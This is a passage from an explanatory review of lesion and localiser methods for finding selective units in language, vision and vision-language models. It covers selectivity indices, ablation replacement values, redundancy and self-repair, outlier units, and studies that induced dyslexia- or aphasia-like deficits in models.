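Jamaa and colleagues tested the vision-language models only on MathVista and MMStar, which consist of questions about pictures. The localiser's sums were text, so the experiment tested whether units that respond to hard written sums are also necessary for visual problems. They found no reliable evidence of this, but a comparison across five models could easily miss a moderate effect, and many of MMStar's questions test perception rather than mathematics.

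Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tried to improve the social localiser. They used GPT-5 to write 100 new stimuli for each condition, modelled on brain-imaging experiments on false beliefs, intentions in conversation, economic games and moral judgements. They also added a stricter, conjunctive way of ranking units. In neuroscience, conjunctive analyses look for regions that respond in several contrasts, not just in the pooled data. With the larger stimulus set, they report causal evidence for social units, where AlKhamissi and colleagues had found little. Tsvilodub and colleagues also report "suggestive" evidence that models use these mechanisms to understand implied meaning.

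Other methods have given much clearer results. Han and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of their response to a contrast. Removing the neurons for a social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9% on average and on tasks in other domains by 2.0%. Removing neurons for language tasks lowered accuracy in other domains by less than 0.5%, so the models could still solve problems posed in words. Han and colleagues also used larger models, removed only 0.1% of neurons and replaced activations instead of zeroing them, any of which may have contributed to the clearer results. Even so, their findings show that a localiser's failure to find social units is weak evidence that a model has none.

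### Units selective for written words

The most direct use of a localiser on a vision-language model has been to study reading. People with dyslexia have persistent difficulty reading despite normal intelligence and schooling, and scans often show reduced activity in the brain region that processes written words. In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a similar deficit in Qwen2-VL-72B, a model with 80 decoder layers.

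They showed the model pictures of written words, scrambled words, faces and objects, and ranked units by how much more strongly each responded to written words than to the other three categories. They then removed more and more of the top units until the model's score on a reading test fell below 65%, which is one standard deviation below the human average. This required removing 6.89% of the units in the decoder's feed-forward blocks.

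In the reading test, ROAR, the model sees a string of letters and judges whether it is a real word. Honarmand and colleagues used 400 strings to set the size of the lesion and another 100 to measure the deficit. They also tested the model on visual puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices and on the Kempler test, in which it chooses which of two pictures matches a typed sentence. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the intact model, averaged over 20 random samples of the localiser's pictures.

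| Test | Word-selective units removed | Random units in the same layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading (ROAR) | −32% | −21% |
| Visual puzzles (Raven) | No significant change | −21% |
| Sentences and pictures (Kempler) | +10% | −13% |

Removing random units harmed all three abilities, while removing word-selective units harmed only reading. The two lesions differed more in their effect on the puzzles than on reading, so the word-selective set is notable mainly because removing it does not harm the other abilities. This is possibly because ranking units by their preference for words leaves in place the units that respond to shapes and objects. Two other models, Molmo-72B and Pixtral-12B, also lost accuracy on reading without a significant change on the puzzles.

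Some of the selectivity may come from choices that Honarmand and colleagues made after seeing the results. They enlarged the lesion until the model failed to read a set of strings, so a reading deficit on those strings was certain. They also tried other parts of the model and kept the feed-forward blocks because the damage was selective only there. Removing word-selective units from the vision encoder, the adapter or the attention blocks harmed the puzzles more than reading, so a preference for written words did not predict which ability would suffer. The puzzle test had only 12 items, and resampling the localiser's pictures does not make up for having so few.

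It is also unclear whether the damaged model has trouble reading the letters or judging whether they form a word. In one error, it accepted the invented word "hus" as a noun meaning "husk", which suggests it had read the letters correctly. Typing the same strings into the prompt would help separate these explanations. If the model failed on typed strings too, the units would probably store knowledge of words rather than be specific to words in pictures. The Kempler result is some evidence against a general language deficit, because the model still understood typed sentences. However, understanding those sentences may not require the ability to judge whether rare strings are words.

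Honarmand and colleagues also argue that the deficit resembles human dyslexia because it concerns sound more than spelling. Accuracy fell by a significant 8% on strings that sound like real words, such as "beaf", while the drop on strings with swapped letters, such as "golve", just missed significance. This does not show that the two drops differ from each other. Honarmand and colleagues took the strings and the matching human data from Luke and colleagues (2023), who drew the opposite conclusion in *Dyslexics exhibit an orthographic, not a phonological deficit in lexical decision*.

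Word-selective units predicted activity in the brain's word region better than random units did, but only in sets of up to about 1.25% of all units. The lesion that impaired reading removed more than five times that percentage, so the comparison with brain scans applies to only some of the units it removed.

The localiser made no difference in a study of aphasia. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA 1.6 a standard 175-picture clinical naming test. They added random noise to the weights of some units in one decoder layer at a time, varying the layer, the proportion of units and the strength of the noise. They then searched the results for error patterns like those of 278 people with post-stroke aphasia.

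For 79.5% of these people, at least one setting matched the number of responses in all seven categories, such as correct names, related words and invented words. Yang, Guan and colleagues then restricted the noise to the units a localiser had selected as most engaged by the naming task. The rate of good matches changed by about one percentage point, within the variation between random runs. Damage to the selected units therefore resembled aphasia no better than damage spread over the whole layer. Having 4,000 settings to choose from may have made it easy to find a match either way.

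### Category selectivity in vision networks and in the brain

The units a localiser finds may have the expected preference but respond quite differently from the brain region it was designed to find. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, applied a standard brain-imaging localiser to 35 vision networks. Every trained network had units that preferred categories such as faces, scenes, bodies or words, and untrained networks did not.

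They then compared the units with nine category-selective brain regions in eight people, using 515 photographs. One comparison used each region's average response to each photograph, and the other used the pattern of responses within the region. The table shows the median correlations.

| Comparison | Average response | Pattern of responses |
|---|---|---|
| One person's brain with another's | 0.71 | 0.47 |
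| Network with brain | 0.56 | 0.21 |

No network matched the brain as well as people's brains matched one another. The differences were also systematic. In the brain, the face region responds about equally to human and animal faces, the place region responds less to scenes that contain people, and the body region is only weakly sensitive to clothing. The networks' corresponding units did not reproduce any of these patterns.

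Dipani and Ratan Murty also removed the category-selective units and tested how well the rest of each network predicted brain responses. The selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting these responses. The test measured resemblance to the brain, not how well the networks recognise objects, so it does not show whether the networks themselves need the units. The work is a conference abstract and gives few details of the individual networks.

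The findings are a reason for caution about the studies of language and reading. AlKhamissi and colleagues and Honarmand and colleagues showed that selective units predict brain activity better than random units do, which is a weak test. Dipani and Ratan Murty used the similarity between people as the standard, and the selective units did not meet it.

### Coordinates without neighbours

The localiser relies on properties of brain tissue that a model's units do not have. Neighbouring patches of tissue tend to respond alike, so a cluster of adjacent selective patches is less likely to be noise than the same number of scattered ones. The cluster also usually appears in roughly the same place in different people, which is a further check against noise.

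The coordinates of a residual stream have no spatial arrangement. Coordinate 17 is no closer to coordinate 18 than to coordinate 3,000, and it has no counterpart in a separately trained model. Layer depth is the only meaningful measure of location. A localiser can show that selective units are concentrated in certain layers, but researchers cannot use spatial clustering within a layer to tell real selectivity from noise.

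The coordinates themselves are also partly arbitrary. Suppose a block reads from the residual stream x by multiplying it by a matrix W. Take any rotation R, replace x with Rx, and replace W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Then

(W Rᵀ)(R x) = W x

and the block receives exactly the same numbers as before. If researchers also rotate everything that the blocks add to the stream, the whole model gives the same answers. Most recent decoders rescale the vector before each block, but this step depends on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, and W can absorb the step's learned weights.

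The rotated model computes the same function, but a localiser would select different units. Suppose sentences raise the first of two coordinates by 2 compared with non-words and leave the second unchanged. A rotation of 45 degrees turns this difference of (2, 0) into (1.4, 1.4). Two units are now selective instead of one, and zeroing either leaves half the original signal. If a rotation spread the difference evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each would change by only 2/√4,096, or about 0.03, and the localiser might find nothing.

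In a feed-forward block, by contrast, each neuron's value passes separately through a nonlinear function, so rotating the values before this function would change the block's output. The objection therefore applies to the units that AlKhamissi et al. and Jamaa et al. removed, but not to the word-selective units in Qwen2-VL.

In these trained models, some coordinates clearly matter much more than others, whatever the reason. Zeroing 0.125% of the coordinates lowers scores by 12 points, which could hardly happen if information about language were spread evenly over all of them, as it would be after a random rotation. The rotation argument mainly weakens negative results, since a model could have a specialised mechanism for social reasoning that does not line up with individual coordinates.

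Selecting individual neurons still leaves the related problem that some features are spread over many units, such as CLIP's representation of San Francisco. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their own localiser has this limitation and also depends on the choice of coordinates. Using the difference between average vectors as a direction, instead of ranking units, would avoid the dependence on coordinates.

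### Held-out stimuli and null contrasts

A rule that keeps the top 1% of units always returns 1,310 units from a model with 131,072, even if none of them is selective. Sampling noise alone would give about that many units a t-value above 2.3, and each would look statistically significant if tested on its own.

Repeating the localisation on held-out stimuli can show whether the selection is mostly noise, in which case two halves of the stimuli will yield different units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran this test on seven language models and 67 grammatical rules, using 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each rule. They located the top 1% of units separately on each half of the pairs. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the rule.

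They also repeated the procedure on a null contrast, using only grammatical sentences and labelling a random half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, about what two random sets of this size would share. The high overlap on real pairs therefore did not come from a few units that are unusually active regardless of the sentence.

A null contrast can also replace the fixed 1% with a threshold that may select no units. Researchers would shuffle the labels many times, record the highest t among all units in each shuffle, and call a unit selective only if its real t exceeded 95% of these maxima. Even the small social localiser, with 10 stories of each kind, allows 184,756 different labellings. If no unit passed, a failed lesion would not be evidence about social reasoning, because the researchers would have removed the wrong units or found none to remove. This check or a split-half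 comparison would make Jamaa and colleagues' results easier to interpret.

Shuffling the labels tests whether units respond reliably to a contrast, but not which difference between the stimuli causes the response. Sentences and strings of non-words, for example, differ in grammar, meaning and the familiarity of the words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues addressed this by swapping nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences, which changed the meaning but not the grammar, and locating the units that responded to the swap. These units overlapped by 13.3% with the units for grammatical agreement, while units for different types of agreement overlapped with each other by 15.3% to 23.2%. The agreement units may therefore respond partly to changes of wording in general, although Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that they mainly capture grammar.

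A model that cannot do the task is another useful control. Han and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, which performed at chance on their reasoning tasks. The method separated language from everything else in GPT-2 but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The finer divisions in larger models are therefore unlikely to come only from the vocabulary of the questions. Dipani and Ratan Murty used untrained vision networks as a similar control.

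Lesions need held-out stimuli as well, and a comparison across tasks. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes lesions of Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons in 17 models, tested on 44 sentences in each language. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but the English lesions were not reliably selective. The paper also combines the two lesions into one measure of interaction:

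(harm to Chinese − harm to English, without Chinese neurons) + (harm to English − harm to Chinese, without English neurons)

This sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, but a positive sum is weaker evidence than a double dissociation. If the first bracket were 8 and the second −1, the sum would be 7 even though removing the English neurons did more harm to Chinese.

A unit can pass these checks without being necessary. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed the units for each grammatical rule and tested the models on held-out sentences, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 when they removed random units. The average drop was 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B but only 0.8 in DeepSeek-7B. Across the 67 rules, the units selected most consistently from the two halves of the data were not the ones whose removal reduced accuracy the most.

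## Why a selective unit need not be a necessary one

Researchers were debating whether selective units are necessary in image classifiers years before Ge and colleagues removed the vision-exclusive experts from Qwen3-VL. An image classifier is a network that assigns each picture a class, such as "cat" or "lorry", from a fixed list.

### The selectivity index

By 2018, researchers had found many units in image classifiers that seemed to detect a particular object or class, and often used these units to explain how the networks worked. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend on such units more than on others. They measured each unit's preference with a class selectivity index, adapted from neuroscience:

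selectivity = (μ(max) − μ(rest)) / (μ(max) + μ(rest))

Here μ(max) is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ(rest) is its average over all the other classes. Activations in these networks are never negative, so the index runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (active for one class only). A unit that averages 6 on cats and 1.5 on everything else scores (6 − 1.5) / (6 + 1.5) = 0.6.

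The index ignores how active a unit is overall. A unit that averages 0.06 on cats and 0.015 on everything else also scores 0.6, although it may contribute very little. An informative unit can also score low. A unit with an activation of 4 on five of ten classes and 0 on the other five divides the classes perfectly into two groups but scores only 0.38.

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In the networks that process photographs, a unit was a whole feature map, the output of one learned filter at every position in the picture.

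In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was close to zero, at 0.095. In an 11-layer network for small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. There was also no evidence that selective units mattered more in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Results were similar when the selectivity index was replaced with mutual information, which also credits a unit for information about several classes.

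Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training. With batch normalisation, units were less selective and networks were more robust to having units removed. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could give a misleading picture of a network. However, they tested only selectivity for classes, and a unit may instead be selective for a feature that several classes share, such as wheels.

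### Losses on single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They trained a network to recognise 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. With 365 classes of equal size, a network could completely lose the ability to recognise one class and lose less than 0.3 percentage points of overall accuracy.

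The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Some loss is expected whichever unit is removed, because a few borderline answers will change and the largest loss among 365 classes will be partly due to chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer's activity and removed random directions instead of units. This produced smaller maximum losses on single classes, so the units were more specialised than chance would explain.

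The original study also found that removing more selective units caused larger losses on the class that suffered most. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, accepted this but pointed out that the relationship is weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Some selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

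A unit's selectivity seems to be a better guide to which class will suffer from its removal than to how much. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most if a unit were removed, based on the unit's selectivity for each class. It was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for guessing among 365 classes. A localiser may likewise identify the ability that a lesion would affect most without showing that the effect would be large.

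### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a unit from a finished network shows only how the network copes without something it was trained to have. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed how selective the units became during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

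A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The classification loss is higher when the network gives less probability to the right class.

In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. The network did worse than it did without a penalty only when selectivity was reduced further. In another network, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by about 2%. Even small rewards for selectivity were harmful, and the largest reward they tried lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to about 25%.

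A network could avoid the penalty by spreading the same preferences over combinations of units, much as a rotation would. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations. The selectivity of these combinations also fell, although it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, just before classification.

These results show that a network can learn to classify pictures well with units that are much less selective. An ordinary network may still use its selective units, since a network trained with a penalty on selectivity may have learned a different method. All the networks were image classifiers, so the accuracy gains may not carry over to models that generate text.

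If selective units are so dispensable, it is puzzling that networks learn them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) followed a 50-layer network through 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. It then fell within a few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

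Removing selective units from the early and middle layers generally did more damage near the start of training than later. Penalising selectivity in these layers from the start left the network clearly less accurate, but the same penalty had little effect if it began after the first pass through the training data. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many selective units in a finished network are left over from an earlier phase of training when they were useful. They speculate that the network at first relies on crude shortcuts, in which later layers reuse class information from earlier ones.

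The evidence has limits. Throughout training, removing random units from the early and middle layers did more damage than removing selective ones, so even at the start the selective units were not the most important ones. In the last layers, removing selective units did more damage, so the selective units there were also more necessary than random ones. A strong penalty might also disrupt early learning regardless of what it penalises. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property would show whether selectivity itself matters.

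### Redundant copies

A selective unit may be unnecessary because the network has another like it. For example, a network might have two units, A and B, that each have an activation of 1 if the picture contains a bed and 0 if it doesn't. The network answers "bedroom" if A + B is above 0.5 and "kitchen" otherwise. Every bedroom in the test has a bed and no kitchen does, so both units have a selectivity of 1.

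| Units removed | A + B for a bedroom | A + B for a kitchen | Bedrooms recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| A | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0% |

As in the earlier example of degeneracy, the damage appears only when both parts are gone. Removing one unit lowers the sum from 2 to 1, so a measure based on the network's scores would detect a change that accuracy does not reflect. If the network used the larger of the two activations instead of their sum, removing one unit would not change the score either.

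If removing a single unit does no harm, that therefore shows only that the network can do without the unit while everything else is intact. Removing units in groups can reveal copies, but the result is harder to interpret. If accuracy collapses when 100 units are removed, they may all be copies of one another, or one may be necessary and the other 99 idle. Comparing the drop in accuracy from removing the whole group with the drops from removing each unit alone helps to distinguish these cases.

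Researchers also need a way to choose which groups to remove, because a layer with 4,096 units has about 8.4 million possible pairs and over 11 billion possible groups of three. Zhou and colleagues built up a group for each class by repeatedly removing whichever unit lowered accuracy on that class the most. Accuracy on the class fell by about 28% after five units and by more than 40% after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. Even this method can miss exact copies, such as A and B in the example above, because removing either one first has no effect.

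Removing units one at a time and removing them in groups can lead to opposite conclusions about whether selectivity matters. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which Amjad and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity does not predict the damage from removing it alone. When they removed units cumulatively, however, they found signs that selectivity is beneficial.

Some training methods encourage a network to copy the same information to several units. Dropout, for example, silences a random fraction of the units at each step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that such copies can protect a network against dropout, but that it needs only enough of them to withstand the fraction used in training. They tested this with dropout of 10% to 30% in networks that had memorised random labels. Accuracy on the training pictures held up until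 about the dropout fraction of units had been removed, and then fell steeply.

### Later layers that compensate

A network can also recover from a lesion without a spare copy of the lesioned part, because removing that part changes the inputs to later layers, which may then respond in a way that offsets the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require training with units randomly disabled.

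*Copy Suppression* (2023) shows one way a model can partly compensate when selective units are removed. In a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to", the next word should be "Anna". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy that name to the output. Later "negative" heads lower the score of a word that earlier parts of the model already favour. Without the name movers, those earlier parts favour "Anna" less, so the negative heads lower its score by less, which makes up for part of the loss.

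The paper measures how much of the repair each later component c accounts for:

share of repair = (y(c) − x(c)) / Σ (y(i) − x(i))

where x is a component's contribution to the right answer before the lesion, y is its contribution afterwards, and the sum covers all components after the name movers. Suppose a negative head contributes −3 before the lesion and −1 afterwards. It has improved the answer by 2 even though it still works against it. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair. Other heads, known as backups, pay less attention to the name while the name movers are working and promote it more when they are gone.

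Researchers could not identify the negative heads as substitutes from a recording of the intact model, because these heads oppose the name movers while both are present. They have to record the later layers again after the lesion, much as Price and Friston proposed scanning patients after brain damage.

Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the loss of a component, is common but usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual heads in models of various sizes and families, replacing each head's output with its output on another text. For example, if a head directly adds 2 to the score of the right word, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.5, later layers have made up 1.5. For many heads late in the model, the layers after them made up some of the loss. A small drop in score may therefore mean either that the head contributes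 little or that later layers have compensated for it. These experiments all used text, so they don't show how much repair takes place when a lesion affects image or audio tokens.

### Units that respond to something else

A unit may also be selective for a category because it responds to a feature that often appears with that category. If most photographs of sharks show blue water and most other test photographs do not, a unit that responds to blue will be highly selective for sharks. Removing that unit will not impair shark recognition if the network recognises sharks by their fins. The localisers that failed to find necessary units for arithmetic and social reasoning may have selected some such units, since hard sums also have longer numbers than easy ones.

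Visualising what a unit responds to can mislead. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give the example of a neuron that responds to random visual noise. A method that generates the ideal picture for this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the pictures that activate it. They argue that researchers too often assume a unit's properties matter to the network without testing whether they do, and recommend stating in advance which result would prove the assumption wrong.

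### Lesions of a microprocessor

It is hard to tell whether a method has misidentified a part's function when nobody knows what the part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They simulated its roughly 3,500 switching transistors while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

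Jonas and Kording first treated the transistors like neurons and measured what each responded to. A few switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. The five transistors they show as examples have no direct role in setting that brightness. They think the apparent preference probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

They then disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors stopped none of the games, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. By the usual logic of lesion studies, those 186 would be specialised for a particular game. If one of them stopped only Donkey Kong and another stopped only Space Invaders,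 the pair would form a double dissociation.

But no transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. Each helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that any program can use. One game may need a certain operation before it shows its first picture while the other two do not, and a fourth game might need it as well. The lesion experiment correctly showed which transistors each game needed to start, but not what those transistors do. Similarly, a neuron that a model needs only for questions about images could perform a general operation that the text questions in the test happen not to require.

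Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the processor was running, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. The size of the damaged part also matters. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable, describes a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and finds that those with faulty displays all have damage to the video card. She concludes that the display needs the video card. She is right, because engineers built the card to run the display, but her conclusion does not explain how the computer works.

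Neural networks may be more like the computer with a video card than the chip with interchangeable transistors. Engineers design a processor's transistors to serve any program, so a "Donkey Kong transistor" has no special link to the content of the game. Training, by contrast, adjusts each unit in a network to improve performance on particular tasks, which can produce units whose roles match categories that people recognise. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls from Zhou and colleagues' network mainly made the network worse at recognising waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. The comparison with random directions suggests that such specialisation belongs to the units themselves.

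The question is open for the brain. Jonas and Kording accept that the brain is far more specialised than their chip and warn against generalising too readily from one to the other, but they also doubt that its regions divide as neatly as researchers often assume. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like a processor's.

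The contrast with a processor is also weaker for a large language model than for an image classifier. A classifier always does the same job, while a language model uses the same weights to translate, calculate and describe photographs. The prompt determines which task it performs, much as a program determines what a processor does. Some of the model's units may therefore be more like adders than bed detectors. Testing a lesion on tasks that were not used to choose the units can help distinguish the two. Removing a true bed detector should make the model worse at recognising beds in new kinds of scene, while removing part of an adder should also impair unrelated tasks that require addition.

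## How the way units are ranked and removed changes the result

To remove a unit, researchers have to replace its output with another value, because later layers still use that output. The value they choose affects how much the model's performance drops, and their ranking method affects which units they remove. Two careful studies of the same model can therefore disagree about which units are important.

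### Zero, mean and counterfactual values

To remove a unit, researchers mainly use one of three values to replace its activation. The simplest is zero. Another is the unit's mean activation over a set of inputs. The third, used in activation patching, is the counterfactual value, which is the unit's activation on a matched input with a different answer.

Suppose a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and the counterfactual input, "The key on the cabinet", with "is". Consider three invented units. Unit A's activation is 51 for plural subjects and 49 for singular ones, unit B's is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and unit C's is always 50. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the mean activations are 50, 0 and 50. The table shows how far each replacement moves each unit's activation on the plural sentence.

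| Unit | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (51 or 49) | −51 | −1 | −2 |
| B (1 or −1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| C (always 50) | −50 | 0 | 0 |

Units A and B carry the same information, but zeroing A changes its value 51 times as much as zeroing B changes B's. Zeroing C changes its value almost as much as zeroing A does, although C carries no information about the subject. During training, the later layers adapted to inputs in which A and C are close to 50, so they may produce nonsense when either is 0.

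If the unit is a coordinate of the residual stream, zeroing it also changes what the next block receives from all the others. Most recent decoders divide a token's vector by the root mean square of its coordinates before each block. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, where one is 50 and the rest have a size of 1, the root mean square is

√((2,500 + 4,095) / 4,096) = 1.27

Zeroing the large coordinate lowers this to 1.00, so every other coordinate is 27% larger when it reaches the next block. Zeroing one of the small coordinates changes the others by less than 0.01%.

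Setting a part's output to zero is reasonable when that part often contributes nothing anyway. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert adds nothing to tokens that the router sends elsewhere, so removing one expert leaves a token in a fairly ordinary state, but removing every expert in a layer does not.

Replacing a unit's activation with its mean avoids large shifts, but the mean can be a value that the unit never takes. A unit that is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5. In a multimodal model, the mean also depends on the mix of tokens. If a unit averages 2 on image tokens and 10 on text tokens, and there are 18 image tokens for each text token, its overall mean is about 2.4. Replacing its activation with 2.4 would change it little on image tokens but greatly on text tokens, so the unit would seem to matter mainly for text. Researchers can avoid this by calculating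 a separate mean for each modality.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle favour counterfactual values in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), because each is a value that the unit takes on a real input. But a counterfactual value gives the model wrong information instead of none, so it can do more damage than the other two. It also leaves a unit like C unchanged, even if the model could not work without that unit. A counterfactual lesion therefore finds the units that carry the difference between two inputs. For example, swapping in activations from another photograph tests which units distinguish the photographs, and could miss units that the model needs for every photograph.

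### Outlier units

Hanna and colleagues cite evidence that units like A and C exist in language models, where some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Even storing these values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that this could explain why performance fell when AlKhamissi and colleagues lesioned language-selective units. A localiser that selects units by differences in activation may tend to pick those with large values, and zeroing them would harm the model whatever they encode.

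AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by Welch's t, which divides the difference between two averages by a measure of how much the responses vary. If all of a unit's values were 20 times larger, both quantities would grow by the same factor and t would stay the same, so larger values alone do not move a unit up the ranking.

An outlier can still rank high if it responds very consistently. Suppose a unit averages 50.5 on sentences and 50 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 240 stimuli in each set, t is about 11, which is very high. The difference is only 1% of the unit's normal value, but zeroing the unit removes the entire value.

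Random lesions may do little damage because they miss a few outlier units, even if the units they remove are involved in language. If a model had six outlier units, a random 1% of its units would miss all six 94% of the time. The smallest lesions of the selected units damaged Gemma-2B far more than LLaMA-3.1-8B, which could reflect either the loss of outliers or a more concentrated language system in Gemma-2B. Repeating the lesions by setting each unit to its mean activation, or by sparing the units with the largest activations, would distinguish between these explanations.

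Hanna and colleagues also criticise a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, which zeroed weights that were important in many languages and called them a core linguistic region. The study did not check whether the lesion spared other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not check this either when they lesioned language units, because their three tests all measure language.

A vision-language model can fail completely after losing very few units. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied two 7-billion-parameter models while they described pictures. They ranked neurons by the size of their activations and, in one model, also by how strongly the output depended on them. They then disabled increasing numbers of neurons, starting with the highest ranked. One model collapsed after losing a handful and the other after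 losing a thousand or more, still a very small part of the network. The collapsed models produced repeated fragments or nothing.

Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The critical neurons were not specialised for vision, because disabling them made the models collapse on text alone as well as on questions about pictures. A researcher who had tested only questions about pictures could have wrongly concluded that they were. After units in the image encoder or the adapter were disabled, the models still wrote fluent descriptions, but these no longer matched the picture.

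### Two rankings of the same neurons

A ranking method can already include a choice of replacement value. One common score estimates the effect of setting a unit to zero by multiplying the unit's activation by the slope used in attribution patching. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing the activation with its counterfactual value, so it multiplies the slope by the difference between the two values.

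If the slope is 0.1 for all three invented units, the first score is 5.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 5.0 for C. The attribution patching score is 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. The first method would therefore select A and C, while attribution patching would select A and B.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* shows how much the ranking can matter. The researchers used the first kind of score to select neurons for Chinese and for English, then lesioned them by setting them to zero. The lesions produced a full double dissociation in only 5 of the 17 models, because the English lesions were rarely selective.

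English lesions may have been less selective than Chinese ones because models process Chinese partly through English, as the semantic hub hypothesis would suggest. Removing English neurons would then harm both languages. But the ranking may also explain the difference. In nine of the models, the researchers selected neurons again, this time by how much more active they were on one language than on the other. English lesions were then selective in seven of the nine. They had been selective in only five of all 17 models under the first ranking, so the result changed in at least two models. Chinese lesions had been selective in every model under the first ranking, but were selective in only seven of the nine under the second.

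The asymmetry between the languages disappears, since both now pass in seven models, although the paper describes it as flipping. Either way, a researcher using only one ranking would have drawn a conclusion about Chinese and English that partly reflected the method. The samples were also small. Of the 44 sentences in each language, the researchers used 32 to select neurons and only 12 to measure the damage.

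In an example without lesions, the same paper examines whether neurons that respond to numbers become steadily more active as the number grows or peak at a particular number. When the researchers ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, none of the top neurons in any model had a peak. This was inevitable because a neuron whose activity peaks at 18 and falls on either side has a low linear correlation. When they ranked neurons by how well a curve fitted their responses, up to 43% of the top 30 had a peak, depending on the model.

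### Overlap and exchange between circuits

Hanna and colleagues also looked for circuits, which must be sufficient for a task, not just necessary. They tested a distinction that Mahowald and colleagues drew between formal competence (getting the form of language right) and functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation). In the brain, the language network supports formal competence but not most functional competence. If a language model had a similar network, its circuits for formal tasks should resemble one another and differ from its circuits for functional tasks.

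Hanna and colleagues studied five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on formal and functional tasks. The formal tasks included choosing the verb after "The keys on the cabinet" and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The functional tasks included naming a country's capital and tracking which object is in which box. Their circuits consist mainly of edges, the connections that carry the output of one attention head or feed-forward block to a later one. For each task, they kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. The average circuit contained 0.7% to 3% of a model's edges, depending on the task.

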